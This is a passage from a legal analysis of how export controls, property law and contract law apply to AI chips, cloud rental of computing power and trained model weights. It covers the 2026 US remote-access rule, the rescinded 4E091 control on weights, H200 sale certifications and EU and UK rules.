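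Chip control therefore supports the reach claim for uses that need a lot of hardware at once. It can still help a government somewhat in slowing a rival's AI industry after the weights have leaked. To guard against a single attack by a small group, the government would have to track every server with eight good chips and, if models keep shrinking, eventually gaming computers too.

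## Does renting out a chip count as transferring it?

A company that needs 2,000 AI chips for six weeks can rent them from a data center abroad, sending in its data and downloading the results over a network while the chips stay in their racks. For years the US government's published position was that selling computing power in this way is not an export. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for some of these rentals without redefining rental as export. It makes a chip's license depend on who will use the chip remotely, and it treats some changes of customer as transfers.

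### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to goods, software and technology (roughly, the information needed to make or use something). Sending any of these out of the United States is an export. In October 2008, when cloud computing was still new, a company asked the bureau whether the regulations also covered renting out computing power.

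The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that a provider does not export a computer by renting out access to it, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider that also sent the customer controlled software or an unpublished manual would be exporting those items, but not the computer. Since the service fell outside the export regulations, the provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

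The same letter shows that the government could already restrict services and remote use. A separate section of the regulations bars Americans from providing any service that they know will directly help with chemical or biological weapons, or with missiles in certain countries. The bureau confirmed that this could include cloud computing. Companies could also export some computers under a license exception, on condition that citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, either in person or "computationally". The condition still applied if the new owner rented out the computer. But the bureau held that it did not apply to clouds that spread work across many machines, where nobody could tell which customer was using which machine.

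Five years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use on a provider's server without downloading it. Officials reasoned that a foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so no software has left the country. DeButts (2014) counted this as the bureau's third opinion on cloud services. The Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that the foreign user can work with the program exactly as if it were installed at home.

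The blog is right about what the user can do on a given day. But a provider can cut off a remote customer at any time, even though it can't take back what the customer has already computed. A seller can't take back a program or a chip that is already abroad.

### Controlled chips in third countries

The controls of October 2022 restricted shipments of advanced chips to China. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, since November 2023 the bureau has also required a license to supply the chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates. This closed one way around the controls, since a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, could no longer receive the chips without a license.

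A Malaysian-owned company could often buy 2,000 chips without a license and rent them to the same Chinese company, which would upload its code and training data and download the finished model. The Malaysian company would possess the chips throughout. US export controls did not bar data centers from doing this, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The alert traces this position to the 2009 opinion.

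*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, the Singapore company senators asked Nvidia about, sold this kind of access to Chinese companies.

Officials had tried before to restrict chip rentals. The 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* was partly meant to limit China's use of data centers abroad (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls*, 2026), but the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The January 2026 rule on selling H200-class chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) contains a narrower restriction, which requires the recipient to screen its own customers and keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. Officials could impose that duty because the recipient needed a licensed shipment, but they had no similar leverage over a Malaysian company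 that needed no license.

### What section 744.24 requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) fills this gap with a new section of the regulations, § 744.24. The section is an end-use control, so whether a license is needed depends on what someone will do with the item, as well as what it is and where it is going.

The new section covers anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. They need a license if they know the chip will go into a data center that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The data center can be anywhere outside the United States. Officials decide applications case by case.

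In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. Suppose a new data center in Japan orders 1,000 chips and its only customer is a cloud company in Singapore with a Chinese parent. A supplier who has seen the customer list can't rely on the Japanese address. The rule also covers indirect access, so adding a reseller between the data center and the Chinese company makes no legal difference, though it makes the arrangement harder to discover.

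The bureau now expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers, though in 2009 it told a provider that it didn't even have to ask a customer's nationality.

The bureau sets the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million TPP (total processing performance), summed across the chips that provide the access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between connected buildings. The rule adds together the chips in "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It also has no exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, so a covered chip is still controlled when it is put into a foreign server.

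Chips that run commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop or choose posts on social media, are exempt. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But a customer could use the same chips to train a language model, and the operator may not be able to tell. The company that wrote to the bureau in 2008 said it could not see which programs its customers ran. An operator who relies on the exemption will need another way to check how the chips are used, such as audit rights in the contract, and a customer with secrets to protect may refuse to grant them.

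The examples below assume a Japanese-owned operator outside the five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, for which the same rule introduces separate licenses. One thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million.

| Situation | License under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships 1,000 H100s to Japan, knowing that a Chinese AI company will rent them all | Yes, for the supplier |
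| The Chinese company will rent only 500 of them, and no others | No |
| The operator buys 1,000 H100s to serve a Japanese bank, then rents them to the Chinese company | Yes, for the operator |
| A Chinese online shop rents all 1,000, only to recommend products | No |
| A data center in Virginia rents 1,000 H100s to the Chinese company | No, because the chips stay in the United States |

### A transfer in which nothing moves

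In the third example, the operator bought the chips lawfully, and they have not moved or changed owners. The operator still needs a license, because the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. Replacing the bank with a Chinese AI company is such a change. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if whoever now has the chips took no part in the original export.

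"Transfer" therefore means something different here than in property law, where a person who transfers a chattel normally gives up ownership or possession of it. The Japanese operator gives up neither, and the Chinese customer acquires a right only to a service, not to the chips. The operator could still face penalties for transferring the chips, even though the customer could not claim them in a property dispute.

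The definition also solves a problem of jurisdiction. The operator is a foreign company serving another foreign company, and neither may have an office in the United States. American regulations continue to apply to a controlled chip when it changes owners, and they cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan because those chips are made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as aligning protections for remote access with controls on physical shipment.

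The rule thus gives some support to a narrow version of the power claim, since under these regulations American authority over a foreign data center depends on a tangible object. But that dependence comes from how Congress and the bureau wrote this body of law. The older ban on helping with weapons programs restricts services by Americans even when no controlled item is involved. In its 2009 letter, the bureau also warned that a provider might need a Treasury license to serve certain countries, under sanctions that restrict services directly.

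Officials may be unable to make the operator obey even if they have a legal claim over it. To detect a change of customer, they need contracts, payment records or a witness, because satellite images and location tracking would not reveal it. Their main threat is to stop the operator from getting more chips, which works only while the operator wants American ones. The bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on their own chip purchases.

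### What 12 million TPP allows

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* uses the same ratio when it equates the 2025 framework's limit of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. At that ratio, 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s.

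A cluster of that size, including its servers, draws about one megawatt. Renting it at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $55,000 a day. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. Nvidia's B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so about 330 are enough.

Eight H100s, which might run one copied model, come to about 126,000 TPP, or 1 percent of the threshold. The 16 B200s needed to run Kimi K3 come to about 5 percent. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough hardware abroad to run a copied model for its own staff without anyone needing a license under this section.

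The threshold is a much bigger obstacle to training. K3's main training run, estimated earlier at 43 days on 5,000 chips, would take about 290 days on 760 and cost about $16 million in rent. A company could not speed this up by running the job across several data centers, because the centers would have to share resources and replicate data, which would probably make them count as linked.

Serving a model to the public is easier to divide among data centers. The service for 10 million people in the earlier example needs about 2,200 chips, and three data centers with about 733 each would all be below the threshold. Each could keep its own copy of the weights and serve its own region. The company would have to give up some efficiency, because if it sent users to whichever site had spare capacity, officials could argue that it was balancing workloads and had linked the three.

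A data center also cannot safely assume that it may count its customers separately. The bureau's introduction describes computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes access for "companies", in the plural. An operator with ten Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each would be under the threshold if customers are counted separately and over it if they are counted together. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting on the threshold and on how chips are added up.

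### Objections from business

Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the bureau issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comments, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rule is already in force, and companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment on it. Advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts before the restrictions began, but it might also have exposed unclear drafting before operators had to comply.

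The commercial effects appeared quickly. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of findings by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or canceled by early December. Some of the delayed business may resume if operators get licenses, so the eventual loss may be smaller. Still, the figure suggests that the threshold is low enough to affect large contracts.

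SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them on chips abroad. This fits the arithmetic above, since a public service is easier to spread over several small sites than a training run is. Training in China would also use up chips that might otherwise have served customers there. The rule could then slow Chinese training without preventing Chinese companies from offering their models worldwide.

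Supporters see the lost business as the purpose of the rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, Representative John Moolenaar, says China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

### Services that began before the rule

Suppose a data center has rented the same 1,000 chips to the same Chinese company since 2024. Continuing the rental involves no shipment and no change of use, so a new transfer that could require a license is hard to identify. The bureau nevertheless gave such operators 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue the service. Those who continue without one "face future export restrictions".

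This wording puts the operator's next order of chips at risk, whereas the bureau could have declared the existing service illegal. An operator therefore has a strong reason to comply if it plans to replace its H100s with newer American chips, but less reason if it has all the chips it needs or can buy Huawei's.

Whether the original shipments were lawful is a separate dispute. American export law forbids people to use or service an item they know was exported illegally. If the 2024 shipment needed a license and had none, the operator's use of the chips could be a violation too. Morrison Foerster writes that the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely.

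The bureau had already raised the issue in guidance on May 31, 2026. It said the license requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents had remained in force even though the government had stopped enforcing the 2025 framework. It also said that, until further notice, the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using their chips, but it did not define that term (Holland & Knight 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that the guidance also directed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which may mean more investigations will follow.

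One argument that the older shipments were illegal relies on the word "for." The bureau describes the existing requirement as covering chips exported "for entities headquartered in" the listed countries. If a Malaysian company ordered 1,000 chips only because a Chinese company had agreed to rent them all, officials could say that the chips were for the Chinese company from the beginning.

The operator would answer with the 2009 opinion, but it dealt with providers whose customers shared a changing pool of machines, and the bureau warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. A customer who rents a whole identified cluster for three years is in a different position. The opinion also addressed the service, not the earlier delivery of the chips to the provider.

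Even so, the operators seem to have the better argument in ordinary cases. Wiley Rein reads the earlier law as permitting such remote access, and the bureau knew about the practice for years before it wrote a specific rule against it. Moolenaar's word "loophole" also fits a practice that the law did not prohibit. The argument is much weaker for an operator that a Chinese company secretly controlled or set up to receive the chips, because the Chinese company may have been the real buyer.

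### Chips that never leave the United States

Section 744.24 applies only to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. When a Chinese company rents 1,000 chips in Virginia, none of these occurs, although the company gets the same computing power as it would from the same chips in Japan. Wiley Rein concludes that the new rule considerably narrows the bureau's older position but does not entirely overturn it. An American provider must still comply with sanctions and with the ban on helping weapons programs, but the 2009 reasoning still applies to ordinary commercial work.

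The Remote Access Security Act would give the government a more direct power by amending the 2018 Act to let officials control remote access to an item as well as its export, re-export and transfer. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill also needs the Senate's approval to become law. The bureau issued its November rule under the existing Act.

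With the new power, officials could require a license for the rental in Virginia, which lets someone use a chip from abroad, without first finding that the chip had been shipped or put to a different use. They could also regulate a long-running service abroad directly. That would resolve the difficulty with the 90-day provision for the future, but not the dispute over past shipments. The bill would still control access to a particular kind of item, so officials would still need a list of covered chips and a way to measure them.

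## Can duties attached to a chip bind the weights trained on it?

When a training run ends, the chips stay in the data center, but the weights can leave over a network. A chip's maker, its owner or a government might therefore want to attach a duty to the chip that also covers what people produce with it. For example, a buyer might promise not to pass on any weights trained on the chip without permission. That promise binds the buyer, but it has much less force against someone who later gets a copy of the weights and has no connection to the chip.

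Private law offers almost no way to reach that person. Export law can go further, because a government can claim authority over a product on the ground that it was made with controlled equipment. US regulations included such a claim over weights from January 2025 to November 2026, but officials never enforced it. In January 2026, the United States attached a narrower duty to some chip sales to China, and that duty still appears to be in force.

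### Conditions that follow a chattel

Suppose a chip maker sells a server on condition that nobody uses it to train models for an army. The buyer agrees, so the maker can sue if the buyer breaks the contract. The buyer then resells the server to a company that knows about the condition but never agreed to it.

If the buyer had sold land, the second company might have to comply. In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), an English court stopped a man from building on the garden in London's Leicester Square, because he had bought it knowing that an earlier owner had promised to keep it open. Lawyers call this kind of burden an equitable servitude.

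Courts have mostly refused to recognize equitable servitudes on chattels. In *Taddy v Sterious* (1904), a tobacco company tried to enforce the minimum price printed on its packets against a dealer who knew about it. The judge held that such conditions "do not run with goods". Courts have disagreed more about ships. In 1926 the Privy Council, then the highest court for much of the British Empire, held that a company that bought a steamship knowing of an existing charter had to honor it. In 1958 an English judge declined to follow that decision.

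Supporters of these servitudes argue that a buyer who knows of a restriction, and probably pays less because of it, has no reason to complain. Opponents reply that goods are resold many times, and that every buyer of a secondhand chair would have to investigate its history. This objection is weaker for AI servers, which are expensive, carry serial numbers and have relatively few buyers. A public register could list the restrictions on each server. Under American law, a lender that has filed a public notice can already enforce its security interest in a server against many later buyers. A legislature could extend this approach to restrictions on use, but judges have shown little sign of doing so.

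Patent owners also tried to use patent law to enforce restrictions on goods they had sold, but the US Supreme Court ruled in *Impression Products v Lexmark* (2017) that they could not. Lexmark sold some printer cartridges at about 20 percent off to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. A microchip in each of these cartridges blocked refilling. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, got around the microchip, then refilled and resold them. Lexmark could not easily sue these companies for breach of contract, since they had signed nothing, so it sued for patent infringement.

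The court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, whether in the United States or abroad and whatever the customer had agreed to. Chief Justice Roberts traced the principle to the common-law rule against restrictions on reselling chattels, and gave the example of a shop that repairs and sells used cars. If the makers of thousands of car parts kept their patent rights after a sale, any of them could sue the shop. The same argument applies to an AI server, which also contains parts from many companies.

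After *Lexmark*, a chip maker can still enforce its contract against the first buyer, but it cannot use its patents to control what later owners do with the chip. Even if a court recognized a servitude on a chip, it would bind whoever held the chip. Someone who downloads weights trained on the chip holds something else, which the chip's seller never owned.

### What a lease preserves

A company that leases out its chips keeps more control, because it still owns them. The lease can limit what the customer does with the chips, and the owner can take them back if the customer breaks its terms. If the customer sells the leased chips, the buyer usually does not become their owner, so the leasing company can recover them even from an honest buyer.

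The common law has long been strict with borrowers who exceed the owner's permission. In *Coggs v Bernard* (1703), Chief Justice Holt gave the example of a man who borrows a horse to ride west but rides north instead. The borrower must pay if the horse is harmed, even if he took good care of it. A customer who leased a server for medical research but used it to train a weapons model would be in a similar position if the server were damaged.

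For this reason, IBM leased its early computers and refused to sell them, and the United Shoe Machinery Corporation did the same with its shoemaking machines. American antitrust law ended both practices when a court ordered United Shoe in 1953 to offer its machines for sale and IBM agreed to similar terms in 1956. Nvidia, which dominates the market for data center GPUs, could expect a similar challenge if it stopped selling chips and only leased them.

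A lease can also contain a promise about weights, such as to give them only to named companies. If the customer breaks the promise, the leasing company can claim damages or ask a court to forbid further transfers. It would need a different claim against anyone who received the weights, such as inducing a breach of contract. In *OBG v Allan*, the English case that confined conversion to tangible things, the House of Lords also held that a defendant is liable for inducing a breach only if they knew of the breach and intended it. A company that paid the customer to break the lease might therefore be liable, but a researcher who later found the weights on a website would not be.

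### Does the owner of a tool own what it makes?

The chip's owner might instead argue that the weights belong to whoever owns the machine that produced them. Three old doctrines govern who owns a new product, and none favors the owner of the tool used to make it.

The doctrine of fruits gives the owner of a thing what it naturally yields, so the owner of a cow owns its calf and the owner of an orchard owns its apples. Civil lawyers also count rent and other money earned by letting a thing out as fruits. But an owner who leases an orchard to a farmer normally gives up the apples in exchange for the rent. If weights were the fruit of a chip, a company that rented out the chip would likewise keep the fee, and the customer would keep the weights. Weights also fit the doctrine poorly, because a chip does not produce them by itself. Someone has to supply the data, the code and the electricity.

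Accession deals with things that become joined. If a garage paints a car with somebody else's paint, the paint becomes part of the car. Roman jurists applied the idea to writing. Gaius reports that letters written on another person's parchment, even in gold, belonged to the owner of the parchment, so someone who wrote a poem on borrowed parchment did not own the finished sheet.

This is the best of the three arguments for the chip's owner, because training leaves weights recorded in the chip's memory. The parchment rule would give the chip's owner that recording. But the recording disappears when the power goes off, and the customer has usually saved the weights elsewhere by then. Modern law also separates ownership of a sheet of paper from rights in the poem written on it. The owner of the sheet can sell it or burn it, but gets no right to the poet's other copies.

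The doctrine of specification decides who owns a new thing made from someone else's materials. Gaius reports that two schools of Roman jurists disagreed about wine made from another person's grapes. One school gave the wine to the owner of the grapes and the other to the maker. The emperor Justinian later chose a compromise. If the product could be turned back into its materials, as a cup can be melted down, it belonged to the owner of the materials. Otherwise, as with wine, it belonged to the maker. Section 950 of the German Civil Code now gives the product to the maker unless the work is worth considerably less than the materials.

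American courts have reached similar results. In *Wetherbee v Green* (1871), a man who believed he had permission cut trees on another person's land and made them into barrel hoops. The trees had been worth about $25 and the hoops about $700. The Michigan Supreme Court held that if he had acted in good faith, he could keep the hoops and pay for the trees.

The owner of a chip has an even weaker claim than the landowner in that case, because specification protects people whose materials have gone into the product. A carpenter who makes a table with a borrowed saw still owns the table. Similarly, training does not use up the chip, and no part of the chip ends up in the weights. Training data is closer to a material, although its suppliers still have it afterwards.

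The result is much the same if the trainer had no right to use the chip. In *Olwell v Nye & Nissen* (1946), a business in Washington state used another man's egg-washing machine for about three years without asking. The state's supreme court let the owner claim money for the labor the business had saved, but nobody suggested that he owned the eggs. If someone secretly used a company's servers to train a model, the company could make a similar claim. The claim might be large if the model were valuable, but it would still be for money, against the person who used the servers.

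### Weights as the product of a plant

Unlike private law, export law has a way to extend duties from technology or equipment to the things made with it. Under a foreign direct product rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over some foreign-made products, without claiming to own them, because of the technology or equipment used to make them. American rules cover TSMC's chips on this basis.

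The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, applied the same idea to weights by adding entry 4E091 to the US list of controlled items. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* summarizes the entry as covering closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The "4" stands for computers and the "E" for technology, so the bureau classed weights as technical information rather than goods or software.

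The entry covered weights that left the United States. A separate paragraph, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, covered weights produced by a "plant" outside the United States if the plant, or a major component of it, was a controlled chip or computer. The rule thus treated the data center where the weights were trained as a factory and the weights as its product.

Suppose a French company trained a secret model in Norway with 2 × 10^26 operations, using 20,000 Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Neither the company nor its data center is American, and the chips have never been in the United States. The rule would still have worked in two steps:

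- The chips were subject to American export law because American technology had helped to make them.
- The weights were subject to it because those chips had trained them.

The French company could have sent the weights to its own data center in Brazil without an American license, as long as the site met certain security standards. This exception covered companies from a group of allied countries that included France. The French company would have needed a license to give the same weights to a Brazilian company.

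A note to the paragraph extended it to further trained or modified weights, and gave fine-tuning and rounding to fewer bits as examples. With these examples, the bureau avoided much of the difficulty of deciding when an altered model becomes a different one. The note did not clearly cover distillation, because it is hard to call a student model's weights a modified version of the teacher's.

The rule also put duties on suppliers of computing power. A company in an allied country that received chips under an exception had to certify that it would not rent them to customers based outside the group for training 4E091 models unless the bureau authorized it. AGORA's text warns that when a cloud company helped such a customer train a model, there was a "substantial risk" that the weights, because they were digital, would leave the country without a license, and the company could then share the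 blame. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and then either apply for a license or tell the customer to do so.

It makes sense to ask during training, because the cloud company still has some control then and can delay the run or refuse the job. Once the customer has downloaded the weights, the company can only report what it knows.

### Why the bureau wanted the rule, and what it left out

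The Bureau of Industry and Security controlled weights as well as chips partly because it believed that sending an advanced model to any foreign country increased the risk of theft, even if the recipient was trustworthy and the country was an ally with strong export controls. It expected this risk to be greatest for the newest and largest models. But it recognized that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and that foreign companies might find uses for AI that American ones would miss. It therefore chose licenses and security conditions over a ban.

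The controls on chips and on weights were meant to support each other. Under chip controls alone, a company could train a model in Texas and send the weights to a badly guarded server overseas. A foreign company could also build its own data center and train an equivalent model if only weights were controlled.

Open-weight models were exempt, however many operations had gone into training them. The bureau judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. American export rules generally don't cover published information, and requiring a license to publish would also have drawn free speech objections. Closed models no more capable than the best open ones were exempt too, since requiring a license for them would achieve little if a foreign rival could download an equally good model.

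Under the exemption, a developer needed a license to send its weights to one company in Brazil, but not to publish them to the whole world. Developers of the most advanced models have a strong commercial reason to keep them secret, so few would publish simply to avoid a license. But the rule offered no protection if a developer did publish a dangerous model.

The threshold would also have become outdated unless officials revised it. Kimi K3's main training run, as estimated earlier, used only about a fifth of the threshold amount of compute. 4E091 would therefore not have covered K3 even if Moonshot had kept the weights secret and trained the model on American chips, although open models were by then only months behind the best closed ones.

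Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and the government announced days earlier that it would not enforce the framework. But the entry for weights stayed in the printed regulations for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded the framework on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that introduced licenses for some chip rentals. The bureau confirmed that it had never enforced the framework.

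Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions that the bureau removed. Without that entry, the foreign direct product rule for weights has nothing to apply to. The 2025 framework had also made the equivalent rule for chips worldwide, and the bureau kept that change. The United States therefore still has jurisdiction over a chip made in Taiwan with American technology, but it no longer has jurisdiction over weights just because they were trained on that chip.

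Nobody knows how well the rule would have worked. Officials have enforced a foreign direct product rule against physical goods. In 2023 the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million after the bureau accused it of selling Huawei more than seven million hard drives, made abroad with equipment that brought them under American rules. Investigators could count the drives and identify the factories. A weights file usually contains no reliable record of the chips that trained it, so investigators would have had to prove which chips had been used from contracts, computer logs or the developer's own publications.

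### The promise in the H200 rule

The duty that the United States attached to chip sales in January 2026 is narrower. Until then, officials reviewed license applications to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China with a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for exporters who provide several certifications, including one about weights.

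The certification applies if the company receiving or using the chips rents out computing power. The exporter must verify that this company and its customers will not transfer weights trained on the chips to any user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS". The more natural reading is that either disclosure or authorization is enough, although the "or" could be read literally to mean that a transfer to a disclosed user also needs authorization.

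A second promise covers people who use a model without receiving its weights. The company must not give barred parties, such as military users, remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips. It could comply fairly easily when selling to a few large businesses, but it would have trouble finding out which of a free chatbot's millions of users worked for a military.

This promise is in some ways broader than the 2025 rule. It has no minimum number of operations, so it covers models of any size. It also has no exception for open weights. Publishing a model gives it to undisclosed recipients, so a Chinese cloud company that trained a model on licensed H200s would seem to need permission before releasing the weights. American export rules generally leave published information alone, and the company might argue that the promise should be read the same way. The government could answer that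 it is enforcing a promise about chips, whether or not the weights fall under its rules.

The promise is much narrower in other ways. It does not apply to a company that uses all its chips for its own models and rents none out. Such a company could sell the resulting weights without breaking this particular promise, although the weights would be no less dangerous. The drafters may have been thinking mainly of cloud customers the exporter had never met.

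The January rule also has no equivalent of the 2025 note on modified weights. A developer might do the main training run on H200s, finish the model on Huawei chips and then pass it on. Officials could reasonably say the model was "trained on" H200s, since it is still partly a product of them. The developer could argue otherwise, especially if most of the work was done on the Huawei chips.

Officials can check the rule's other conditions far more easily. The processing capacity exported to China may not exceed half of what American customers have bought of the same product, and sales records can show whether it does. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance. But no test can show what a customer will do with a model that does not exist yet, so the exporter has to rely on what the recipient says, and the recipient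 may have to rely on what its own customers say.

The bureau intends to check certifications routinely, but it may have had little time to do so. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, had pressured staff to speed up approvals. This suggests that staff were under pressure not to spend long on the promises about weights, though it does not show that anyone ignored them.

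### Does the condition still stand?

The condition still appears to be in force as of early December 2026. The November rule amended the same part of the regulations, but neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of that rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes a repeal of the H200 policy.

In practice, the condition is unlikely to cover many new chips, since Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center products from that generation there in the quarter that ended on October 25, and that it did not say why it stopped or whether the halt was permanent. The Chinese government has also restricted H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology.

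Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, all of which sell cloud services. AsiaOne relays a report that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could repeat Kimi K3's main training run in about 22 days. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips have already reached the country they were licensed for, although they cannot train anything while they are in a warehouse.

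### Electronic transfers in Europe and Britain

The European Union and the United Kingdom also control exports that involve no shipment. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, defines "export" to include sending software or technology abroad electronically, making it available electronically to someone outside the EU, and reading technical information aloud over the telephone. Britain kept an earlier EU regulation with similar wording after it left the EU, and has its own powers over technology transfers under the Export Control Act 2002.

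All three systems define software as programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", a phrase taken from lists that dozens of countries agree on. The phrase does not exclude downloads from the controls, because it defines only what software is. The definition of an export separately includes electronic transmission, so sending a recorded program abroad electronically counts as an export. This avoids the problem in *ClearCorrect*, where the American trade commission had power only over "articles".

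Under British guidance, whether sending data counts as an export depends on where the sender and the intended recipient are, regardless of where the servers are or what route the data takes. Under American rules, sending a file abroad with strong end-to-end encryption has not counted as an export since 2016, provided that the sender does not deliberately store it in certain countries, including China. Giving a foreign recipient the key can count as an export. The American approach fits the way networks operate better than a rule about borders does, because an encrypted file is useless until someone can decrypt it.

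| | United States | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sending controlled technology abroad over a network an export? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the control list name the weights of general AI models? | Not since November 2026 | Not on the 2025 list | Not on the 2025 list |
| Do the rules follow an item after it has left? | Yes, to later countries | Mostly only through promises made to get the license | Mostly only through promises made to get the license |
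| Do they claim things made abroad with controlled tools? | Yes, including AI chips | No | No |

A developer in Paris can therefore usually send a model's weights to a customer in Brazil without a license. It would need one if it knew the weights were for a chemical weapons program, because EU law restricts even unlisted items in such cases. British and American law have similar restrictions. All three systems generally exempt openly published weights from their ordinary control lists.

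The last two rows of the table matter most for duties attached to a chip. If a German company sells chips to a data center in Malaysia, German officials can demand a statement of how the buyer will use them and can refuse future licenses if the statement proves false. EU law gives them no general claim over a model that the data center then trains. Only the American rule of 2025 extended jurisdiction to weights because of the chips used to train them.

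The United States still controls some transfers of weights through ordinary export rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the bureau has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export. Unpublished weights probably count as unlisted software or technology under the general rules, which require a license mainly for embargoed countries and barred users. These duties depend on where the weights are and who receives them, regardless of which chips trained them.

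### Enforcing a duty after the copy has gone

Governments punish people for transferring information. In 2008 a federal jury convicted John Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of offenses that included giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to restricted data from an Air Force drone project. He received a four-year prison sentence. The prosecution may well have made other researchers more careful, but it could not undo the disclosure to the students.

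The same would be true of weights. Suppose a cloud company in Shenzhen receives 10,000 H200s under a license and promises to keep the weights trained on them from undisclosed users. It then sells a model to a company not named in the license, and an employee of that company posts the weights online.

The cloud company has broken its promise, so American officials could fine it and stop it from receiving other controlled goods. The exporter could face penalties too if it knew the promise was false. American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, and prison sentences of up to 20 years for deliberate violations. The buyer of the model could be liable if it knew about the restriction and helped break it. Someone who downloads the weights in Argentina has made no promise and probably doesn't know which chips trained the model.

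The cloud company might also be hard to punish, because it may have no property in the United States and Chinese courts are unlikely to collect an American fine. As with chip rentals, the most practical threat is to cut off its supply of chips. That threat is weaker now that few H200s are on their way to China, although a company that wants other American technology could still lose access to it.

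## Can the law govern weights without treating them as property?

The law can put duties on people without settling whether model weights are property. It can forbid an engineer to copy weights, require a developer to guard them, or order a company to delete them. These duties avoid much of the trouble that copying causes for the law of possession, because one order can cover every copy a person holds. But a court has to know whom to order and be able to punish them if they refuse, whereas a shortage of chips can hold back even people no one has identified.

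### Weights as trade secrets

In the United States, a developer's best protection for closed weights is probably trade-secret law. Information qualifies if it is valuable because other people don't know it and can't easily discover it, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* says that the weights of the most advanced models "comfortably satisfy" this test. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) says only that weights can "potentially" be trade secrets. It adds that trade-secret law, unlike patent law, doesn't require a human inventor, which helps because a training algorithm sets the weights.

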